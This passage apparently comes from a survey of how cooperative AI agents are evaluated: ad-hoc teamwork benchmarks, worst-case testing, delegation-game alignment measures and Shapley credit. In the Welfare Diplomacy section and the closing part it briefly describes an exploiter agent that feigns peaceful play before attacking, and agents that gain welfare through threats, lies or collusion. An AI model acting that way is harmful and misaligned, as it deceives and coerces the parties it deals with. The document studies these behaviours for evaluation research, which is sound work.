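They tested the remedy in a five-round game where two players earn 1 for choosing the same side of a coin, but either can sabotage the game, which ends it and gives the team −1. Partners trained only to maximise regret from the start almost always chose sabotage in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. Adding the simple competence term with λ = 5 still left an average sabotage probability of 0.21, while the remedy almost eliminated sabotage.

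These theorems limit which partners the program generates, but they do not guarantee how well the agent will do with any partner. The restriction also removes grim triggers from training, including partners like the robot chef that an agent might meet. Removing them is reasonable if the aim is to learn cooperation, but a safety stop in another company's car is not sabotage, and an agent should know how to avoid triggering it.

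### How well ROTATE works

ROTATE alternates between two phases. In the first, it keeps the agent fixed and trains a new partner, together with that partner's best response. In the second, it trains the agent with partners drawn evenly from all those generated so far. Wang and colleagues avoid concentrating on the worst partner because the agent might then spend all its training time on regret it can't remove, as in the task with two objects.

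ROTATE was tested in five Overcooked kitchens and a foraging game where two agents collect apples. In each task, the agent played with 9 to 13 new partners. The table shows its lowest score with any of them, as a share of the estimated best response's score. CoMeDi generates partners that cooperate badly with each other, PAIRED generates partners that maximise regret without a competence condition, and Minimax Return generates partners that minimise the agent's reward.

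| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | PAIRED | Minimax Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Foraging** | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| **Cramped Room** | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| **Lowest of the six** | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

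ROTATE also had the highest average in every task except Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen where each cook can reach everything needed to make soup alone. Cooks there don't need each other's help, so practising with hostile partners prepares an agent well, but it leaves the agent almost helpless in the foraging game, where the agents depend on each other.

When paired with agents that imitate recorded human players, ROTATE scored between 0.61 and 0.87 times what two such agents score together. CoMeDi scored slightly higher than ROTATE in two of the five kitchens but only 0.43 in another.

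The last row of the table is close to the candidate definition, with six games, a short list of partners for each, and the best response as the benchmark. ROTATE scores 0.34 on this measure, well ahead of the other methods but far from perfect. But the researchers trained a separate agent for each task, so the score evaluates the training method, not a single agent's ability to handle an unfamiliar game.

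The benchmark is also an estimate. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for this research, reports that training a best response from scratch often underestimates the best score achievable with a partner. If a team scores 60 and the estimated best is 80, its ratio is 0.75, but if the true best is 100, the ratio should be 0.6. Such an error for a single partner can change which partner has the lowest ratio. Wang and colleagues reduce this error by raising an estimate whenever any tested agent beats it.

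*JaxAHT* also compared ROTATE with other algorithms under equal computing budgets, and found that none was consistently best. It ranks them by their average over partners, so this does not directly contradict ROTATE's lead in the worst case, but it is a reason not to assume that ROTATE would keep that lead with a different set of partners.

### Partners who can change their ways

ROTATE's practice partners react only to the current situation, so they can't learn from the agent's past behaviour. An agent trained with them learns to follow its partners, so it never finds out when a new partner could have switched to a better convention.

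In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) train an agent with some partners who know a single convention and others who can adapt to several, but not all. The agent learns to try a valuable convention first and to give way if the partner doesn't follow. When conventions differed in value, this raised scores by 10% to 50% with adaptive partners and lowered them by up to 5% with rigid ones. In an assembly task where every convention had a different value, the agent scored 53.7 with adaptive partners, compared with 14.5 for the best earlier method. Agents trained by older methods often got stuck in this task because agent and partner each waited for the other to commit.

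Probing can also raise a worst-case score. Suppose a game lasts 20 rounds, and two conventions give 2 points and 1 point per round, while a mismatch gives nothing. An agent that mismatches for one round and then follows its partner gets 19 out of 20 points with a partner who knows only the worse convention. With an adaptive partner who opens with that convention, it gets 19 out of a possible 40, so its worst-case score is about 0.48. An agent that keeps playing the better convention for five rounds before giving way gets at least 15 out of 20 with the partner who knows only the worse one. If the adaptive partner switches within those five rounds, the agent gets at least 30 out of 40 with that partner, and its worst-case score rises to 0.75.

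## Testing with new partners and new games at once

An agent that has learned to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in one environment may fail in another. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* with a small grid game in which two agents earn points while they stand on two different green squares. Agents trained by self-play settle on a convention, such as red going up and blue going down, and fail with a partner who has learned the reverse. Fictitious co-play (FCP) trains an agent with many self-play partners, saved at different stages of their training, so it can learn to take whichever square its partner leaves free. But this agent fails when the squares are moved slightly, because it has trained on only one layout.

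In Overcooked, agents trained in a single kitchen, either by FCP or by a stronger method called E3T, also earned nothing in any of 100 new kitchens. Jha and colleagues think these agents memorise movements, such as walking to the third square from the left, without learning that soup requires onions.

The paper's own method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), still uses self-play but draws the kitchens from a huge range of possibilities. CEC agents coped with new kitchens and also did better with new partners. When agents were paired with strangers trained by the same method, CEC agents outscored FCP and E3T agents in the five standard kitchens, even though the CEC agents had never seen those kitchens and the others had trained in them. In a study with 80 people, CEC agents scored higher than FCP agents and lower than E3T agents, but people rated them the most adaptable and least frustrating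 partners.

Training in many games does not fully replace training with many partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested all four combinations of familiar or new partner and familiar or new game, using a task in which two agents had to meet at one of two goals. With familiar partners and familiar goal positions, every method did well. Self-play and FCP failed when the goals moved. CEC handled new positions but did worse with new partners, probably because a rule like "take the left-hand goal" works in every room when the partner is a copy of the agent, so self-play never corrects it. When both changed, CEC scored about half as much as the paper's own method, which trains an agent with a varied population in varied environments. In Overcooked, 73 people also scored higher on average with agents trained this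 way than with agents trained by CEC or four other methods.

Even this design does not fully separate the two changes, because an unfamiliar partner leads the agent into unfamiliar situations. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues, 2025) added such situations to training and found that this helped independently trained agents coordinate. An agent that seems to misunderstand its partner may therefore sometimes be failing to recognise an unusual state of the game.

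Agents also need to cooperate with familiar partners in new games, as when a household robot helps the same person with a different chore. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026), the agent estimates what its partner can do. Knowing that someone can't carry bulky objects is useful in many chores, whereas a policy trained for one chore usually isn't.

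### Melting Pot and the Concordia contest

The usual design for such tests comes from Melting Pot, a test suite for learning agents. It separates a game's rules and setting, called the substrate, from the background players. The agents under test are called focal players. A scenario combines a substrate with particular background players, and developers do not see the test scenarios while training their agents. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, count more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios in the 2022 version.

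Focal players can be residents or visitors. Residents outnumber the background players, so the test is whether they keep cooperating when, say, a freeloader joins them. Visitors are in the minority and have to work out the local conventions. Convoy software might do well as a resident on a motorway where nine cars in ten use it, but badly as a visitor on one where only one car in ten uses it.

Smith and colleagues adapted this design to language-model agents for the Concordia contest in 2024. The players' interests only partly coincide in its five substrates, which include friends choosing a pub, fruit merchants haggling over prices, and workers deciding whether to strike. The 25 teams each wrote code to direct the same small model, Gemma 2. For the final test, the organisers varied the time, place and number of players, and added background players the teams had not met.

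The agents averaged 0.426 over 14 held-out scenarios, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), though they came close to 0.9 in one scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' simple "rational agent" baseline. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion or negotiation. Gemma 2 is old, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. But several participants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios, which is a good reason to keep test scenarios secret.

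### How new is a new kitchen?

Jha and colleagues built their training kitchens from the walls of the five standard kitchens and placed the pots, onions and plates at random. They left out the standard kitchens, but their agents still trained on the same floor plans. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, object that this assumes access to the test kitchens. They retrained CEC agents and tested them in 32 other kitchens, including mirrored, rotated and squeezed versions of a simple square room. The agents earned an average reward of 0.46, while a single soup is worth 20.

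Both teams may be right, because they drew their new kitchens from different classes. A claim of success in new kitchens is incomplete unless it specifies which class they came from.

In the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, the training program also places the walls, without reference to the test kitchens. Ruhdorfer and colleagues compared four ways of choosing training kitchens:

- Domain randomisation places everything at random.
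- PLR replays kitchens that seem useful for learning.
- ACCEL also edits such kitchens.
- PAIRED trains a generator to build kitchens where one of two trainee agents does much better than the other.

None of the training methods worked well. Even when partnered with copies of themselves, the best agents, trained with PAIRED, delivered two soups in only about 15% of episodes. An "oracle" agent trained in the test kitchens almost always delivered two.

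### Rankings by average and by minimum

The researchers then paired these agents with new partners of varying skill in the five standard kitchens. The averages below come from their per-kitchen results with partners trained by FCP. The last column gives the lowest ratio of each agent's score to the oracle's score in the same kitchen.

| Training method | Average reward | Worst kitchen | Lowest share of oracle's score |
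|---|---|---|---|
| **PAIRED** | 31.2 | 2.46 | 0.111 |
| **Domain randomisation** | 22.2 | 1.32 | 0.060 |
| **None (random moves)** | 21.0 | 1.95 | 0.059 |
| **ACCEL** | 20.4 | 2.46 | 0.089 |
| **PLR** | 19.7 | 1.78 | 0.069 |
| **Oracle** | 70.3 | 22.08 | 1 |

Excluding the oracle, domain randomisation ranks second by average score but last by score in the worst kitchen, behind random moves. The same reversal occurs with a second population of partners. If each score is divided by the oracle's, which is closer to the candidate definition, random moves rank last, because their worst kitchen is then a different one. The scores in the worst kitchen differ little compared with the variation in the results, so the lower ranks mean little. It is much clearer that every method nearly failed there, since 2.46 is about an eighth of a soup.

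The benchmark by Jing and colleagues tests a different approach, in-context reinforcement learning, where an agent is supposed to adapt from its record of recent play without retraining. One method, algorithm distillation, imitates agents that are improving. Another, the decision-pretrained transformer, predicts what an expert would do next. The training data came from play with 80 partners trained by reinforcement learning. The test partners follow hand-written rules and range from those that contribute almost nothing to those that can cook alone.

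Both tracks of the benchmark use new partners, one in familiar kitchens and the other in new kitchens. Wrong deliveries subtract points, so scores can be negative. "Worst" is the lowest result across all pairings of a kitchen with one of four partner families.

| | Familiar kitchens: average | Familiar kitchens: worst | New kitchens: average | New kitchens: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm distillation** | 8.1 | −18.0 | 2.6 | −2.2 |
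| **Decision-pretrained transformer** | 7.4 | −23.4 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| **Random moves** | 7.4 | −5.0 | 8.0 | −1.0 |

In familiar kitchens, algorithm distillation has a slightly higher average score than the other agents, but the lowest score of an agent that moves at random is by far the best. In new kitchens, the random agent has the best average, and the transformer has the best lowest score. That score is 0, which shows little skill, because an agent that never delivers a dish avoids every penalty. In both kinds of kitchen, much of the average comes from partners who can cook alone.

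The agents also showed almost no sign of adapting. Their scores stayed flat over 100 episodes with the same partner. Larger models and longer records of past play helped only a little.

Jha and colleagues report averages. Comparing minimum scores instead could not put FCP or E3T ahead of CEC in the 100 new kitchens, because both methods scored zero in all of them and rewards there are never negative. CEC would tie with them if it failed completely in even one case.

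*JaxAHT* trains a separate agent for each task, so it tests agents with new partners but not in new games. It ranks methods by their average performance over partners. Agents that explicitly model their partners did better in Overcooked, where the cooks take on different roles, and worse in a small version of the card game Hanabi. Ranking methods by their minimum over tasks could therefore easily produce a different order from ranking them by their average.

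The Concordia contest ranked its agents mainly by Elo, the rating system used in chess, and checked the result with three other rules. All four rules gave the same top three. But an agent that narrowly beat every rival in 13 scenarios and scored 0 in the fourteenth could come first by all four rules, even though its minimum score would be the lowest possible.

### What random tests can establish

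The worst results above are all averages over several partners or episodes, so some individual pairings were probably worse. Even a carefully measured minimum over tested cases does not guarantee the same minimum for untested ones.

Suppose an agent fails in 1% of all pairs of a partner and a game. If an evaluator draws pairs at random, 300 tests miss every failure with probability

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$$

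After 300 tests without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the agent fails in less than about 1% of pairs. In general, the evaluator needs about 3/*p* tests in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*. For a failure rate below one in 100,000 pairs, this means about 300,000 tests.

This calculation assumes that every test uses a fresh partner and a fresh game. Many studies instead test a few partners, each in the same few games. Suppose 30 partners each play the same 10 games, and all failures come from one type of partner, who makes up 1% of the population and ruins every game. The evaluator has run 300 tests, but the chance that none of the 30 partners is of this type is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. Jing and colleagues' four families are an even smaller sample of the ways a partner might behave.

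The number of games matters in the same way. If the 14 Concordia scenarios were a random sample, an agent that passed all of them could still fail in up to 19% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. But they are variations on five themes that the organisers chose, so the 19% limit does not apply to other kinds of game.

Measurement errors distort the minimum in the opposite direction, making it too low. Suppose an agent's true score is 0.5 with each of 100 partners, and each measurement has a typical error of 0.1. The lowest measured score will be about 0.25 on average, although no partner is worse than any other. Retesting the agent with the partner that appeared worst, and using only the new results, removes this bias. Adding partners can never raise the measured minimum, so comparing an agent tested with 10 partners to one tested with 1,000 is unfair to the second.

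Random tests cannot guarantee a minimum score, however many are run. An agent may score at least 0.6 in a million tests and 0 in the next. The evaluator has learned that such low scores are rare among the pairs it draws from. This is valuable if the agent will meet partners in the same proportions, but much less reassuring if partners can look for the agent's weaknesses.

### Searching for bad cases

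An evaluator can also search for the agent's weaknesses. A search program starts with a partner and a game, changes them slightly, and keeps the changes that make the agent do worse. It can find failures that random tests would almost never find.

Searching only for low welfare is a mistake because it will turn up games that nobody can play. About a quarter of the random kitchens in the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge were impossible to solve. PAIRED avoids rewarding such games by looking for a gap in performance between two trainees, which appears only if one of them succeeds. ROTATE similarly compares the agent with a best response when it searches for difficult partners.

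A case found in this way puts an upper bound on the agent's worst-case score. If the agent earns 20 with some partner and another policy earns 80 with the same partner in the same game, that score is at most 0.25, apart from measurement error. The bound holds even if the second policy is far from optimal, because a better policy would only lower the ratio. The evaluator must still check that the partner and the game belong to the stated class.

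An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence, because the result depends on how the program searches. Suppose a fault works like a secret handshake and appears only after one particular 20-move sequence out of about a million. If near misses look normal, the program has nothing to guide it and does no better than random testing.

Programs that generate training cases may not search for the worst ones. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) favours partners at the edge of what the agent can currently learn. This is sensible for training, but it might never produce a hopelessly difficult partner.

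Search can establish a guarantee if it covers every combination of partner and game in the class. For example, a class might contain the 144 types of two-player, two-action games, with fixed payoffs for each type, a fixed number of rounds, and partners that remember only the last round. If neither player makes random choices, a partner is defined by its opening move and its reply to each of the four possible outcomes of a round, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible partners. An evaluator can test all 4,608 combinations of partner and game, and the lowest result is then a guarantee for this class. If partners remember two rounds, there are about 2 million possible partners and 300 million combinations, which a computer can still test. If they remember three rounds, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible partners for each game, so a guarantee would need a mathematical argument that covers many of them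 at once.

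## Separating the agent's contribution from the partner's and the game's

Even a test that covers every partner and every game gives one welfare figure per pairing, which depends on both players. Suppose the agent's car and another car fail to form a convoy. The agent may have misread a signal, the other car may have sent the wrong one, or the road may have been too crowded for any convoy. Welfare is equally low in all three cases, but the agent is at fault only if it misread the signal.

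High welfare can be misleading too. In Overcooked, a partner who can cook alone may deliver plenty of soup while the agent stands idle. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) object that researchers studying cooperation with unfamiliar partners judge teams by task reward alone, which doesn't show how the players work together. They propose measuring how much the players rely on each other's actions to reach their shared goal.

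### Four measures for delegated decisions

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, separate several causes of low welfare. In a delegation game, each person (the principal) leaves all decisions to one AI agent, and the agents then play against or alongside each other. The aim is high welfare for the principals, defined as the mean of their payoffs. Four measures, each between 0 and 1, describe what can go wrong:

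- Individual alignment is how similar an agent's preferences are to those of its own principal.
- Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to each other's.
- Individual capability is how close an agent comes to a best response, given its own preferences.
- Collective capability is how far the agents, as a group, improve on the result of selfish play.

The two kinds of alignment are features of the game, while the two kinds of capability are features of how the agents play it. An appendix to *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* gives an example where two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beach road. The cars' payoffs depend on speed and comfort, and their passengers have their own preferences.

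| | Cars' payoffs | Cars' total | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both take the autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| **Only the first takes the autobahn** | 6, 2 | 8 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| **Only the second takes the autobahn** | 2, 6 | 8 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| **Both take the beach road** | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

Comparing a car's preferences with its passenger's requires a common scale. In this example, we subtract the midpoint of each player's payoffs from each payoff, then divide by the largest distance from that midpoint. The first car's payoffs become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's become −1, 0, 1 and 0. They differ most in the third row, by 4/3. Individual alignment is 1 minus half the largest difference, so it is 1/3 for the first car. For the second car, it is 5/6.

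Collective alignment compares each car with an imaginary agent that cares only about the cars' total payoff. Here it is only 1/3, because each car does best with the autobahn to itself. If both could have that, their total would be 12, but the best available total is 8. No amount of skill can close that gap of 4, so this part of the shortfall is due to the game.

The cars reach their highest total whichever of them takes the beach road, but their passengers get 10 in one case and only 6 in the other. So two cars can cooperate perfectly with each other and still serve their passengers badly.

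Another way to measure the game's contribution is to calculate how much of their payoffs the players would have to exchange before self-interest led them to the best joint outcome. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends this idea from simple games to three environments from the Melting Pot test suite. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If each player gives a third of its payoff to the other, a lone defector keeps 2, the same as if it had cooperated, so it no longer gains by defecting. A game that needed a larger exchange would be a harder test of cooperation.

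### Half marks in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Individual capability is based on the range between an agent's worst and best possible responses to the other players. An agent that always secures at least 90% of this range scores 0.9, and its error ε is 0.1. Collective capability is the largest δ for which the agents' welfare is at least

$$w_\varepsilon+\delta\,(w_\star-w_0)$$

where *w*⋆ is the highest possible welfare and *w*₀ is welfare at the worst Nash equilibrium, as in the price of anarchy. *w*_ε is the lowest welfare the agents can end up with when each one's response is within its own error of the best. If the agents are perfectly rational, *w*_ε equals *w*₀.

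In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, mean welfare is 2 if both cooperate and 1 at the equilibrium. Perfectly rational agents who reach 1.5 therefore have a collective capability of (1.5 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0.5. This score stays the same if every payoff rises by 100, unlike the ratio of achieved to best welfare.

The score depends on using the equilibrium as the zero point. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of language-model agents, uses a similar formula but lets the evaluator choose the baseline for each game. If the baseline is random play, the same agents score 0, because random play in this game gives the same mean of 1.5 that they achieve.

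Collective capability is also a property of the group, and dividing it between the members requires further assumptions. Two agents who both cooperate in half the rounds and both defect in the other half get an average payoff of 1.5. A permanent cooperator and a permanent defector get 0 and 3, which also average 1.5. Both pairs score 0.5, although one agent does all the cooperating in the second pair.

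The group's score also reflects outside help, because Sourbut and colleagues count welfare gained through commitments, communication, norms or institutions. In CoopEval, for example, the same six models did far better with contracts than without any mechanism.

An evaluator has to measure individual capability separately, while the agents are acting alone, because successful cooperation can otherwise look like incompetence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent that cooperates with a cooperator gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting.

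### What the principals can lose

Sourbut and colleagues combine these measures in an upper limit on the principals' loss, which is the gap between their highest possible welfare and what they get:

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i\,(1-IA_i)\;+\;r\big[(w_0-w_\varepsilon)+(1-CC)(w_\star-w_0)\big]\;+\;R$$

Each part of the formula has its own cause:

- The sum is the loss from agents who want something different from their principals. *IA*ᵢ is individual alignment, *n* is the number of principals, and *m̂*ᵢ is larger for principals with more at stake. *K* converts differences in preferences into payoffs.
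- The difference *w*₀ − *w*_ε is the loss from individual mistakes.
- The product (1 − *CC*)(*w*⋆ − *w*₀) is the loss from poor cooperation, where *CC* is collective capability. The factor *r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units.
- *R* is the loss that can arise when the agents give some principals more weight than the principals' own welfare function does.

The proof first replaces each principal's payoffs with its agent's, which introduces an error of at most the first term. The definition of collective capability then limits the remaining part, the agents' own welfare loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with perfectly aligned, rational agents, only the cooperation term is left, and its value of (1 − 0.5) × (2 − 1) = 0.5 is exactly what the principals lose.

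The last term, *R*, is needed because perfect alignment and perfect capability don't ensure the highest welfare for the principals. Suppose the second car's payoffs equal its passenger's, but the first car's are twice its passenger's. Doubling the payoffs doesn't change the car's preferences, so alignment is still perfect. One plan gives the passengers 2 and 5, and another gives them 4 and 2. The passengers' total is higher under the first plan (7 against 6), but the cars' total is higher under the second (10 against 9). Sourbut and colleagues prove only that such agents reach a Pareto-optimal outcome for their principals, and both plans are Pareto-optimal.

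The term for individual mistakes can be large even when the mistakes are small. For any error above zero, there is a game whose only equilibrium is ideal for everyone, but in which agents making errors of that size can lose almost all the welfare. For example, suppose two players each get 1 if both choose A. If both choose B, each gets 0.0099, and one who switches to A alone gets 0.01. A third action always gives nothing, and A is always the best choice. Two players who settle for 99% of what they could get by switching alone can stay at B, with less than 1% of the best welfare. An evaluator who saw only the result would probably judge both players hopeless. Small mistakes do less damage in many other games, including the smooth games in research on the price of anarchy, where a small regret has a limited effect on the welfare guarantee.

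### Capability is hard to see in data

Sourbut and colleagues also tried to estimate the four measures from samples of play in 100 random games with up to 10,000 outcomes. They found alignment far easier to infer than capability. An evaluator can estimate alignment just by comparing the players' payoffs in the outcomes that occurred. Capability depends on how much better or worse the agents could have done, and agents with a fixed level of skill may never reach those better or worse outcomes.

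If payoffs are never negative, the lowest welfare observed divided by the highest gives an upper limit on collective capability, provided that the sample is large and varied. This limit can be useless, however. For example, agents who get a welfare of exactly 1.5 every time in the Prisoner's Dilemma have a ratio of 1.5/1.5 = 1, although their true score is 0.5. The evaluator has to know the game, or see other agents play it, to learn that a welfare of 2 was possible.

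### Replacing the agent

The most direct way to measure one agent's contribution is to replace it with a reference agent, keep the partner and game the same, and compare the results. The candidate definition does this if its benchmark is the best welfare any agent could achieve with the same partner. The reference is then an ideal agent, and a score of 0.8 means that the ideal agent would have achieved 25% more welfare. Altruistic regret compares the partner's payoff with its payoff in a particular equilibrium, so it needs no reference agent.

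Crediting an agent with the welfare that would be lost without it is less reliable. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents who give the same perfect answer, worth 14. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so each gets a credit of 0. The credits can also add up to more than the welfare produced. In Bach or Stravinsky, if two friends meet at Bach, welfare is 3, but it would have been 0 if either had stayed at home. Each friend therefore gets a credit of 3, for a total of 6.

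The Shapley value avoids both problems. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, and credit each with the welfare it adds on arrival. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* agents, *S* is a group that has already arrived, and *v*(*S*) is the welfare with only that group present. As *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, the values add up to what the full team gains over an empty one, and an agent that never changes the welfare gets nothing. The three agents with the same answer get 14/3 each, and the two friends get 1.5 each.

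But a game for two can't run with one player, so the evaluator has to decide what an absent player does. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) has a fixed baseline policy act for absent agents. The choice of baseline can change the answer completely, even for two friends who always meet at Bach:

| What an absent friend's stand-in does | Each friend's credit by replacement | Each friend's Shapley value |
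|---|---|---|
| **Stays at home** | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Tosses a coin** | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| **Always goes to Bach** | 0 | 0 |
| **Always goes to Stravinsky** | 3 | 0 |

In the last row, two stand-ins would meet at Stravinsky, for a welfare of 3. The first friend to arrive goes to Bach, which prevents the meeting and lowers welfare to 0. The second friend's arrival restores the meeting and brings welfare back to 3. Each friend is equally likely to arrive first, so each friend's possible credits of −3 and 3 average to 0.

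The same problem occurs in experiments. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) compared three ways of simulating an absent agent. In one experiment, the Shapley values obtained by leaving the agent idle differed by an average of 73.1 reward units from those obtained by giving it an action taken from another player. The paper favours the idle agent in that setting because the other two methods incurred penalties unrelated to the real agents. But an idle agent would not be a neutral reference in motorway driving, where it would be a car that nobody was steering.

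Shapley values also require a lot of computation, since ten agents can form 1,024 different groups. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) reduces the computation with an approximation that removes one agent's part from a recorded interaction and leaves everything else unchanged. This has the same weakness as external regret, because the other agents might have acted differently without that agent.

Comparing agents across many partners doesn't require an absent player. If one agent does better than another with the same partners in the same games, neither the partners nor the games can explain the difference. But the result depends on which partners are chosen. In one round of Bach or Stravinsky, an agent that always chooses Bach and one that always chooses Stravinsky both average 1.5 if half the partners choose each concert. If nine partners in ten choose Bach, the averages become 2.7 and 0.3,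 even though the agents haven't changed and neither has any skill. A minimum over partners is less sensitive to these proportions, and both agents score 0 as long as each kind of partner is present.

### What a selfish player would have done

An agent can also bring about high welfare without intending to. *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) defines cooperation relative to the outcome a self-interested player would have brought about in similar circumstances. The method treats the other players' behaviour as a fixed part of the environment and works out what a selfish planner would do within a chosen horizon. This turns a game with many players into a planning problem for one, which is much simpler to solve.

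*Samuel Barnett FPO* (2024), Princeton University's announcement of Barnett's doctoral defence, explains that the measure is meant to distinguish genuine cooperation from cases where everyone acts selfishly and the outcome happens to be the same. If a partner has already gone to the Bach concert, a selfish friend would go there too, so joining the partner doesn't count as cooperation, even though welfare is as high as it can be.

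An agent's measured contribution depends on the horizon as much as Shapley values depend on the baseline. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma faces a tit-for-tat partner who is about to cooperate. Over a single round, a selfish player would defect, for a total payoff of 3, so an agent that cooperates raises the total to 4. Over many rounds, defecting brings retaliation, so a selfish player would cooperate in all but the last, and the cooperative agent would hardly differ from it.

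People seem to use a similar comparison when they judge others. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argue that whether one person helped another depends on what the person intended and what difference the action made.

This contrast is the wrong thing to maximise for a welfare guarantee. An agent that joins its partner at Bach for selfish reasons has done everything the partner could want, and a higher score for self-sacrifice wouldn't improve the result. The contrast is more useful for predicting how an agent will behave when circumstances change. An agent that cooperates only to avoid retaliation may stop when its partner can no longer retaliate.

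### A version of Diplomacy where peace pays

A designer can look for a game in which skilled players produce high welfare, instead of separating skill from cooperation afterwards. *Welfare Diplomacy* tries to do this by changing the board game Diplomacy, in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over territory. In the standard game, the first player to capture 18 supply centres wins, so the players as a group have nothing to gain, and deception and betrayal are valuable skills.

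In the new version, the game lasts a fixed number of years and has no winner. Each year, players earn points equal to their supply centres minus their military units. A player with five centres and two units earns three points. Everybody can earn more by disarming, but a disarmed country is easy to invade.

The designers wanted skilled play to depend more on abilities that help all the players than on abilities such as betrayal. For a simplified version of the game, they prove that equilibria exist in which everyone disarms, and that earlier disarmament is better for everyone. Nobody has time to rearm and attack if the players disarm only in the final winter, but disarming earlier requires them to be able to organise a joint response against anyone who rearms and attacks, so the better outcome takes more cooperative skill.

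In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, both now old models, achieved higher Nash welfare with copies of themselves than random players did. The researchers also designed an exploiter that began by playing like the GPT-4 agent. Once the other players had few units left or three years had passed, it switched to a program trained for conquest in ordinary Diplomacy, and it later disarmed again to collect points. A single exploiter gained at the other players' expense. The researchers describe their agents as "extremely dovish and credulous" because they kept attributing peaceful motives to players who were already attacking them.

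So the rules align skill and welfare more closely, but not completely. Peace earns the most points among players who can defend themselves, but skill at conquest still earns points against players who can't. An agent can also achieve high welfare with copies of itself and yet be completely helpless against a different partner. The researchers add that future tests should try to distinguish cooperation from collusion.

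### Cooperative skill and its other uses

A high score may reflect general ability, such as planning well or reading instructions carefully. Tewolde argues, however, that AI agents' failures to cooperate are not caused only by insufficient reasoning. An agent can also look more cooperative than a stronger one because it is too weak to recognise that it would gain by defecting. Tilli warns in the Cooperative AI Foundation's post on agent properties that such incompetence could give false reassurance about how later, more capable agents will behave.

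Even real skill at dealing with others may be harmful. Tilli lists persuasiveness, coerciveness and deception among the properties that affect cooperation, without saying which properties are desirable. An agent that understands what its partner believes can explain a plan more clearly or lie more convincingly, and one that can make credible commitments can promise to share a gain or threaten to destroy it.

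A welfare score can be higher when a player makes threats. In the game of Chicken described earlier, two players who both yield get 2 each, a total of 4. If one convinces the other that it will dare whatever happens, the other yields and the payoffs are 4 and 1, a total of 5. An evaluator who adds up payoffs would rate the bully as the better cooperator. An egalitarian score would reverse the ranking, because the lowest payoff falls from 2 to 1.

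A related problem is that measures of influence may not distinguish help from threats. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Shapley values to estimate how an agent's actions affect its teammates, without using data on anyone's payoffs. The method measures how uncertain the teammates are about what to do and how well their preferences agree. Teammates may be less uncertain because the agent has helped them, but a credible threat could also leave them in no doubt about what to do.

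Varying the agent's instructions would help to separate its ability to cooperate from its inclination to do so. An evaluator could run the same agent with the same partners twice, asking it first to maximise everyone's total payoff and then its own. If welfare is high only in the first case, the agent is able to cooperate but doesn't do so by default. Games of pure conflict could test general strategic skill. If two agents do equally well in those games but one achieves much higher welfare where interests partly coincide, general skill probably doesn't explain the difference. The evaluator would still have to look at how the more successful agent got its partners to cooperate, since it may have used threats or lies.
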